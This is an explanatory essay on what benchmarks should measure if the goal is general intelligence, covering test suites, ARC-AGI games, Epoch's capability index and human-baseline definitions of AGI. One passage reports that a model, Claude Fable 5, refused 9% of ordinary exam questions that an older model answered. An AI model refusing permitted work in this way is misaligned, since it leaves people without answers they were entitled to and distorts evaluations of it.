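# What should benchmarks measure if the goal is general intelligence? Test suites, paid work, earnings and task time horizons

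## What general intelligence means here and what a benchmark can show

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that can do the wide range of tasks that people can do. Researchers track progress towards it mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets them compare AI systems. The most familiar kind is the test suite, a set of questions or problems with checkable answers. Other benchmarks measure how many moves a system needs in an unfamiliar game, how well it does assignments from a paid profession, how much money it earns, or how long a task it can complete, based on the time people take to do the same task.

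Developers and researchers disagree about which of these results would show that a system is close to general intelligence. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a useful case because it has several kinds of results.

### One model and several verdicts

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based games that come without instructions. ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% in one test setup (the software around a model during a test) and 99.9% in another. The research group Epoch AI combines results on many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Astra ranked first with 166, two points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra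 leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put it three points behind Fable 5.1 on software engineering.

Epoch AI also gave models some of its staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Astra and Fable 5.1 led with an average of 65%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published new results in November. According to a news summary, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models including Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week but fall short of people where the work calls for judgment.

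GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded Astra in November, has similarly mixed results. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that it scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in the more favourable setup. But Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that it and five other models all fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at the September launch of GPT-6 Astra that he personally believes the company has reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). ARC Prize described Astra as a step change but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, called the ARC-AGI result impressive but no proof of AGI, and expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks" (Marcus, 2026, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*).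 EconoTimes noted that OpenAI had reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of paid professional work, which left open whether the model meets the company's definition of AGI (*GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%...*, 2026).

Everyone in this exchange accepts the scores, but they disagree about what the scores are evidence of because they mean different things by general intelligence.

### Definitions, and the measures that go with them

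OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, how a system acquired its skill doesn't matter, so one that had mastered each occupation separately after vast amounts of practice would qualify, but a very quick learner that had not yet mastered any would not. The direct evidence is therefore a system's work. Professionals can compare its output with a human colleague's, or a tester can count what it earns. The definition doesn't specify whether "most" refers to occupations, working hours or wages. Economically valuable work also includes physical jobs such as plumbing, which tests at a computer can't measure.

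In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), who teaches entrepreneurship, counts an AI as AGI if it equals the majority of human experts in "most intellectual tasks you can do with a computer", which excludes physical work such as plumbing. He concedes that this leaves out most actual jobs, where computer work is one task among many. Even by this definition, he judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 only "almost" AGI. He told it to start a business that would need no more than twenty minutes of his time a month, and it produced a plan that would have impressed him from a team of MBA students. He stopped the experiment before the model could run the business, and thought that running one consistently and independently was probably still beyond it.

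OpenAI's own wording has varied. A page on its website, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", while Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restates the company's mission without defining the term. An earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft attached contractual consequences to AGI. Brockman said at the Astra briefing that this is no longer the case, and he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) quotes these remarks in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, from a report in The New Stack.

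"Generally smarter" is closer to how psychologists treat intelligence, as a range of mental abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose abilities at least equal "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built over more than a century by studying which mental tests people tend to do well or badly on together. It tests AI systems in ten domains with material adapted from tests for people. The total score runs from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

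The shortfall was uneven. Systems of that period did well on tasks that rely on knowledge and very badly at storing new long-term memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition requires parity with people across the whole profile, so such a system fails however high its best scores are. Anyone who accepts this definition will want a wide range of tests, at least one for each ability, with results from people for comparison. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) argues that existing efforts do not yet provide this, because they miss parts of human cognition and lack sound comparisons with human performance.

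ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn every skill that people can learn, and to do so "as efficiently as a human can". Under this definition, a high score on familiar tasks is weak evidence, because practice may explain it. A benchmark has to use tasks that are new to the system and measure how much experience the system needs to learn them. In the more favourable setup, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels. ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra AGI, because the benchmark's games have a narrow scope, deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, whereas the definition covers any skill that a person can learn.

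### Performance and generality

In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scheme, *Levels of AGI*, that separates two quantities that all these definitions combine. Performance is how well a system does a given task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a chosen level of performance. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), which collects rival definitions, compares the scheme to the levels engineers use for self-driving cars.

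*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises the performance levels. A "Competent" system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A system can reach one of these levels in a single field (narrow AI) or across most tasks (general AI). AlphaGo, which plays the board game go, was a narrow Virtuoso. The general systems of about 2024 only reached "Emerging", the level below Competent.

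Under this scheme, Astra's 98% on FrontierMath is evidence of performance in one field. Its weaker results matter more for generality, because a general rank depends on the minimum level a system reaches across most tasks.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that Morris and colleagues allow only two values for generality, narrow and general. They proposed five degrees instead, based on the breadth of tasks a system has mastered, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts. Both versions require a list of tasks. To judge whether a system handles most of them, someone must first decide which tasks belong on the list, how finely to divide them and how much each one counts. In practice, benchmark designers make those decisions by choosing what to include.

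### How a benchmark works

A benchmark needs tasks and a rule for scoring them. MMLU, a test suite from 2020, is about as simple as a benchmark can be. It consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects from astronomy to international law, and the score is the share of correct answers. Random guessing gives 25%. The scoring rule for ARC-AGI-3 is more elaborate and depends on both whether a system completes a level and how many actions it needs.

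A score depends on both the model and the test setup, which gives the model its tools, memory and limits. (Researchers also call the setup a scaffold or harness.) Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores differ because they came from different setups. In ARC Prize's standard setup, which is the same for every developer's models, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The alternative uses features that OpenAI built for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations. On its "low" reasoning setting, Astra scored 17.5% in the standard setup and 98.0% in the alternative. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, one to compare models under equal conditions and the other to show how well a model does with its developer's own features.

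The human baseline is the result, or the time taken, when people attempt the same task. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles, and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. Astra's 96% is therefore a comparison with successful players, not with everyone who was tested. Other testers use different baselines, so "human level" can mean quite different things on different benchmarks. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a well-educated adult, METR pays programmers and times them, and Epoch AI applies the standard it expects of its staff.

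### From a score to a claim about ability

Intelligence is an ability. *AI Evaluation* (2014) defines a cognitive ability as a property that allows an individual to perform well in a range of information-processing tasks. Nobody can observe such a property directly, so testers have to infer it from scores on particular tasks.

The strength of the inference depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its designers say it measures. For example, a set of mathematics problems in convoluted English has low construct validity as a test of mathematics if models fail it by misreading the English. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading conferences, warns that weak links between tasks and the qualities they are meant to measure can lead to poorly supported claims and misdirected research. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model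 evaluations* (2026) applies to AI a check that goes back to the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl in 1955. If two benchmarks both measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and more strongly than either set of scores correlates with scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity).

Even a valid benchmark can become saturated, meaning that the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Scores on MMLU rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, but Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, observes that since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, where the differences could be noise. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% would be suspicious.

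Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. If that data includes a web page with an exam question and its answer, the model may reproduce the answer without working it out. Benchmark designers can guard against this by keeping tasks private, but a developer can still train a model on similar tasks. Hong and colleagues compare this to teaching a school student to the SAT.

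### What people want the measurement for

Deciding whether a system is general is only one reason to measure it, and a benchmark that suits one purpose may suit another badly. Forecasters, for example, need a scale for comparing models released years apart, such as METR's, which uses the time tasks take people. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, now a researcher at METR, forecast that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By March, she thought her forecasts were much too conservative because the best estimate had already risen from about five hours to about twelve (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Limiting a benchmark to software tasks is acceptable for forecasting software abilities, but it is a serious defect for deciding whether a system is general.

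Safety thresholds call for tests of specific dangerous abilities. OpenAI classed Astra as its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity under its preparedness framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. Fried explains that such a model can potentially find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing and kept the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. This one dangerous ability was enough for OpenAI to act, regardless of how general the model was. At METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) likewise focus on abilities that could speed up AI research, and report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these are getting harder to measure.

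People choosing a product may not want the most capable model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores much higher than the smaller Claude Opus 5.5 on some benchmarks, but he uses Opus for most things and finds it better for editing. He keeps Fable for difficult, complex or long tasks.

A benchmark's purpose also affects which tasks it includes. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance, which deliberately leaves out government and real estate. They think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP, as they say OpenAI did for GDPval, because they want to track frontier models and expect the effects of AI to fall very unevenly across the economy. However, anyone applying OpenAI's charter, which refers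 to "most economically valuable work", would be wrong to leave out whole industries.

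## The case for suites of questions with checkable answers

Test suites are cheap to run. Once experts have written the questions and agreed on the answers, a program can check a model's answers against the stored ones, and anyone with access to the model can repeat the test. Every model gets the same questions, so researchers can compare systems from different developers and, until the suite saturates, from different years.

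Writing the questions costs less than some of the alternatives. Humanity's Last Exam, a suite of 2,500 expert questions, had a prize pool of $500,000 according to Epoch AI, or $200 a question. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to time how long its tasks take people, so a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, as Lee points out. That would pay for forty exam questions. Having many questions also keeps chance errors small. If a model can answer 65% of all questions of some kind, its score on a random 2,500 of them will usually be within two percentage points of 65%.

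Suites can also show where a model is weak. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) describes results on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people work out the missing piece of a visual pattern. The top models of 2025 did worse than most people when given the puzzles as images. Given text descriptions of the same puzzles, they scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. Both versions require the same logic, so the models probably had trouble seeing the puzzles rather than reasoning about them. Someone grading a finished consulting report can tell that it is poor, but can rarely isolate the cause this way.

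### Four suites and their scores

The best-known suites form a sequence, because designers have responded to saturation by writing harder questions.

| Suite | Contents | Early score | Recent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (2020) | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 43.9% (GPT-3, 2020) | 90.2% (GPT-4.1, 2025) |
| GPQA Diamond (2023) | 198 graduate-level science questions | about 39% (GPT-4, 2023) | 96.0% (GPT-6 Astra, 2026) |
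| Humanity's Last Exam (2025) | 2,500 expert questions in over 100 subjects | 8% (best model, early 2025) | 74.2% with tools (Claude Fable 5.2, 2026) |
| FrontierMath (2024) | Advanced and research-level mathematics problems | under 2% (best models, 2024, original set) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, 2026, hardest tier) |

Lee notes that companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores. GPQA Diamond has saturated too. Its questions cover biology, chemistry and physics, and experts wrote them so that the answers would be hard to find with a web search. CodeSOTA, a site that tracks benchmark results, reports that specialists with doctorates score about 65% in their own field and experts from other fields score 34%, while guessing would give 25%. In OpenAI's launch table for Astra, the other five models score between 92.6% and 95.3%. With Astra included, the gap between the best and worst models is about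 seven questions.

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built *Humanity's Last Exam* to replace these suites with much harder questions. Nearly 1,000 experts, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, contributed questions. Only questions that leading models of the time failed went on to reviewers with graduate training, so the low starting scores were partly a result of how the questions were chosen. The best model in the paper scored 8%. Lee gives 13.4% as the early best, for o3-mini, which OpenAI released about a week after the benchmark came out.

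Scores have risen quickly since then. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview led in January 2026 with 38.3%, according to the University of Sydney (2026). By June, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had reached 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them, according to figures R&D World (2026) collected from the developers. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

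Comparing these scores takes some care because they depend on the tools a model can use and on how testers treat refusals. Tools such as web search added 5.5 points to Mythos 5's score in June but 10.8 to the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions when the testing company Artificial Analysis ran it on the exam. Its score of 53% was the highest at the time, but an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the questions it refused. The article also reports that Fable 5's standing on such tests dropped significantly where testers counted refusals as failures.

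FrontierMath consists of original problems written by mathematicians. Each has a definite answer, such as a number, that a program can check, though finding it may take a specialist hours or days. On the hardest tier, Astra scored 97.6%, compared with 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 73.2% for Claude Opus 5. Alongside Astra's launch results, OpenAI published a proof, which Astra had helped to produce, that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart. The best previous bound was 240. A model that had only learned exam technique could not have done this, so at least in mathematics, high scores have gone together with real ability.

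Astra does not lead on every suite. It scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, behind Fable 5.1's 65.0%. This is a good reason to use several suites, but anyone who wants an overall ranking must then decide how to combine the scores.

### Combining many suites into one number

The simplest method is to average the scores, but this treats ten points on an easy test as equal to ten points on a hard one, and it requires a score for every model on every test. Old models have rarely been run on new tests, and developers stop running old tests once they saturate.

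The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, avoids both problems with item response theory, a statistical method that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the approach, and Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index lists 41 component benchmarks. The method gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score P is

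P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D))).

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. As its ability rises above that level, its score approaches 100% more and more slowly.

Suppose that a = 1 and that two models have abilities of 2 and 1. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 0, they should score 88% and 73%, a gap of 15 points. On a much easier benchmark, with a difficulty of −3, they should score 99.3% and 98.2%. Their abilities are the same as before, but the gap has shrunk to about one point, which a few faulty questions could hide. The gap is widest when the difficulty is 1.5, halfway between their abilities, where they should score 62% and 38%. The models near the top of GPQA Diamond may therefore differ more in ability than their scores suggest.

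The same formula can compare models that have never taken the same test. A model that scores 73% on the benchmark with a difficulty of 0 has an ability of 1, and so does a model that scores 12% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 3. This comparison requires knowing how much harder one benchmark is than the other, which Epoch AI learns from models that have taken both. With enough overlap, it can link GPT-4 to the models of late 2026 through a chain of benchmarks, even if no single benchmark is useful for all of them.

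A program estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by searching for values that would make the observed scores likely. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model qualifies only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. This makes sense because, as the arithmetic above shows, scores near 0% or 100% carry little information about ability.

The slope determines how sharply a benchmark distinguishes between models near its difficulty. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty on its scale, 145.4: WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC Prize's original ARC-AGI puzzles. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Astra's two-point ECI lead over Fable 5.1 would therefore mean an expected score at most about four percentage points higher on a benchmark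 with WeirdML's slope, and about ten on one with ARC-AGI's.

The scale's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and compares the scale to chess Elo ratings, which have no maximum. The estimates also have wide margins. In one set of results, GPT-5.4 was estimated at 156.2, with a range of 153.7 to 163.8 (Epoch AI).

The index is an important advance for the defence of test suites because it answers the complaint that every suite soon becomes useless. A saturated suite still helps to place older models on the scale, and a new suite can extend the scale upwards. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a single suite measures precisely but only over a narrow range of ability if its questions are similar in difficulty, while a suite of varied difficulty covers a wide range with more noise, unless it has many more questions.

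But no ECI score corresponds to general intelligence. The index ranks models by their performance on the benchmarks Epoch AI has collected, and its formula assumes that one number per model is enough to describe that performance. A highly specialised model can get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. The index is therefore more useful for forecasting than for judging whether a system has the full range of human abilities.

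### A suite built from human intelligence tests

*A Definition of AGI* starts from that range. Hendrycks, who also led the work on MMLU, and 32 co-authors took their domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human cognition. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), they started with a list of 16 broad abilities and left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. They defined ten domains from the rest, each worth 10 points out of 100.

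| Domain | What the tests require | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding, composing and correcting text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information just presented | 2 | 4 |
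| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Many of the tasks are easy for people. One is to summarise the ending of a novel draft that the user showed the system the day before. Another is a question about Napoleon's strategy in a South African campaign that never happened, which tests whether the system will invent an answer. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately test what one well-educated person can do, whereas Humanity's Last Exam draws on the combined knowledge of nearly 1,000 specialists, and no individual could answer most of it. GPT-5 could therefore do research-level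 mathematics and still get no points for remembering the previous day's conversation.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* describes fixing the domains in advance as a strength, because nobody can then quietly drop one after a favoured model fails it. It also identifies a gap in the definition, which doesn't specify whether a system must act on its own initiative or can qualify by performing only when prompted.

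*A Definition of AGI* describes tasks and gives examples instead of providing a fixed set of questions. A person judges whether a system can do the tasks, using the best tests available at the time. This makes the score harder to inflate by training on known questions. But two graders may reach different totals, as the authors accept, so the method loses some of the repeatability that makes suites attractive.

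In August 2026, the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed official scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. This matters because GPT-5 is more than a year old and some of its weaknesses were already shrinking. On part of a spatial reasoning benchmark called SPACE, Khoja and Hiscott report a rise from 43.8% for GPT-4o to 70.8% for GPT-5, against a human average of 88.9%. They expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps but thought long-term memory storage would need a breakthrough. Khoja, a co-author of the definition, gave a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% on it by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

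To score a current model, a tester would have to decide whether its notes count as memory, which the 2025 results did not settle. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can keep notes as it works and search earlier parts of a long session. A system with good enough notes could recall yesterday's novel draft. However, Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds such as very long inputs in place of memory, or web search in place of recall. They argue that these workarounds hide a weakness and fail when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. If notes count, newer models may have gained several points in the one domain where GPT-5 scored zero.

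Weighting the domains equally is another judgement call. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding up domain scores at all, because strength in one domain then makes up for total failure in another. The paper instead uses a range of averages that penalise uneven scores to different degrees. If a system scores 90 in one domain and 10 in another, the arithmetic mean is 50, the geometric mean is 30 and the harmonic mean is 18. Fourati averages the results across the whole range from harmonic to arithmetic. By this measure GPT-5 drops to 24%, from an arithmetic mean that Fourati gives as 58%, and GPT-4 drops to 7%.

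The objection is sound, and Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede it. They say that a system scoring 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile with the total. The profile is more informative than either their total or Fourati's figure of 24%. Fourati's figure is also less convincing than the objection. A single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny constant, whose size greatly affects the result. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16%, but it would be about 31% with a constant of 0.1%.

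Google DeepMind's framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Testers would give a system private tasks for each faculty, in varied formats, and have a third party audit the results. They would then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The resulting profile would show what percentage of these people the system beats in each faculty, without combining the results into a total score.

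According to the framework, a system below the median in any faculty would probably struggle with some ordinary work. A system above the 99th percentile in all ten faculties would match almost anyone in the sample, though the authors would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions. This human baseline is more precise than "a well-educated adult" but less demanding, since it only requires people to have finished secondary school.

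DeepMind would also test a system together with its built-in tools, so Astra's notes would presumably count as memory. DeepMind admits that this is awkward, because it is like saying that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. It would include the tools anyway because developers often don't disclose how their systems work, and because users would learn little about a model's performance in practice from tests without its usual tools.

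So far the framework is a plan, and its published profiles are of hypothetical systems. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* reports large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When Google DeepMind announced the paper in March 2026, it also launched a public competition on the data-science site Kaggle to build the missing tests.

### Can a finite set of questions represent general ability?

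In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Deborah Raji and colleagues argued that a benchmark can't measure general ability. The title alludes to a children's book in which Sesame Street's Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything. Its rooms hold arbitrary collections, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues compared this museum to benchmarks that are presented as tests of general ability. They thought designers couldn't choose a fair selection of tasks because there is no complete list to choose from. They preferred benchmarks for specific, clearly described purposes.

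Defenders can reply that a test doesn't need to contain everything it measures. A poll of a thousand people can represent millions, because the pollster knows which population the sample comes from and how it was drawn. *A Definition of AGI* partly meets this condition because it borrows a list of abilities from psychology, although it then represents only the abilities on that list. Humanity's Last Exam does not meet it, because contributors sent in whatever questions they chose and the organisers kept those that models got wrong. Fable 5.2 can therefore probably answer a much larger share of academic questions than the 74.2% it got right on the exam. Phan and colleagues themselves say that a high score would show expert performance on closed, checkable questions but would not on its own indicate AGI.

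*Measuring what Matters* looked at how well benchmark designers handle such problems. Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, published up to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened those down to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each benchmark, the reviewers recorded what it was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its authors concluded.

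Almost every article had at least one weakness. About 78% defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. More than a quarter relied at least partly on convenience sampling, taking whatever questions were easy to obtain. The review gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score there would not predict how it handles larger numbers. Only 16% of the articles used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, 32.4% included a comparison with people, and just over half offered evidence that the benchmark was valid.

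The reviewers' judgements were somewhat uncertain, since two reviewers who assessed the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies published outside these conferences, and Humanity's Last Exam, which came out too late to be included. The findings are strong evidence about common practice, but they don't show that any particular suite is bad.

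Most of the faults are also fixable. Bean and colleagues recommend that designers define the ability precisely, test its components separately, sample questions systematically, report uncertainty and study models' errors. They apply this advice to GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and judge it a generally valid test of primary-school mathematics. They are more doubtful of it as a test of general logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. This objection is weaker than Raji and colleagues', and it allows for good suites as long as nobody draws conclusions about abilities that the questions don't isolate.

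Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University quoted by the University of Sydney, thinks a static test can't capture what matters about people, which is their ability to tackle questions that nobody had previously imagined. Better sampling wouldn't answer that objection, but a suite can include tasks that require learning during the test. *A Definition of AGI* has one in which the system must work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on its guesses. The task is worth one point out of 100, which GPT-5 didn't get.

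## The case for testing how fast a system learns new tasks

François Chollet, a computer scientist who later co-founded ARC Prize, sees the ability to learn new tasks as the core of intelligence. He argued for this view in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which also introduced the first ARC-AGI benchmark.

### Skill and intelligence

Chollet points out that a system can be skilled at a task because its developer trained it on vast amounts of data about the task or built knowledge of the task into it. In the extreme case, a program with a stored reply to every chess position would play perfectly without working anything out, and whoever compiled the replies would deserve the credit. High skill at a known task is therefore weak evidence of intelligence unless the tester knows what went into producing that skill.

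What does show intelligence, for Chollet, is flexibility, or how well a system copes with tasks that nobody prepared it for. He treats intelligence as a process and skill as its output. He then defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skill over a range of tasks, taking three things into account: priors (the knowledge it starts with), experience (the data and practice it gets) and generalisation difficulty (how far the tasks differ from that practice). Leaving out its weights and averages, his formula comes down to

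intelligence ∝ generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and learn a new card game to the same standard, one after ten games and the other after 10,000. A tournament would rank them equal, but Chollet's measure would score the first much higher.

A fair comparison also requires people and systems to start with similar knowledge. The ARC-AGI benchmarks therefore rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the facts that objects persist, that shapes have an inside and an outside, and that some things move with a purpose. They avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols.

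The 2024 dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. An elderly judge, for example, may learn new games slowly and still reason superbly about law. Chollet's argument also matters less if general intelligence is defined by valuable work, as OpenAI defines it, than if it is defined by the ability to handle tasks that nobody can foresee.

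### A universal measure that nobody can compute

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already proposed a mathematical definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

π is the system, or agent, and μ is an environment, meaning anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that simulates the environment. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a program could simulate, and the result, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

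The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.

Unlike Chollet, Legg and Hutter measure performance without adjusting for built-in knowledge. Learning still affects the score, because no designer could prepare an agent for infinitely many environments, and a slow learner misses rewards while it is still learning. Their measure covers every computable environment, whereas Chollet ties his to the range of tasks that people can handle.

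Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. The sum has infinitely many terms, and no general method can find the shortest program for every environment, because that would require knowing which shorter candidates run forever. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe it as only "asymptotically computable", meaning a calculation can approach the true value but may never reach it.

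The weights are also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. A rule for choosing between explanations doesn't obviously settle how much each environment should count towards intelligence.

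Chollet's formula has the same practical problem, because it also measures information by the length of the shortest program. ARC-AGI is a workable substitute for the formula. The benchmark requires little knowledge, gives the test-taker little experience of each task and is designed so that every task is new.

### From grids to games

The first two versions of ARC-AGI consist of puzzles on coloured grids. A simple puzzle might show two example pairs of grids. The first grid in each pair has several green outlines on a black background, some closed and some with a gap. The second grid is the same except that yellow fills the closed outlines. The test-taker then gets a new grid, with outlines of other shapes and sizes, and has to produce its partner cell by cell without being told the rule.

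ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but requires several steps of reasoning. According to ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds for one from the second.

Version 3 replaces the puzzles with games, in what *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes as the first major change of format since 2019. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what it has learned. A system therefore has to explore, work out the rules, identify the goal and plan how to reach it.

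The score depends on how many actions the system takes. For each completed level it is

S = (h / a)²,

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the AI took. If people need 10 actions and the AI takes 20, it scores 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. The ratio h/a can't exceed 1.15, which limits the benefit of finding a freak shortcut. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15. A system that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40% for the game.

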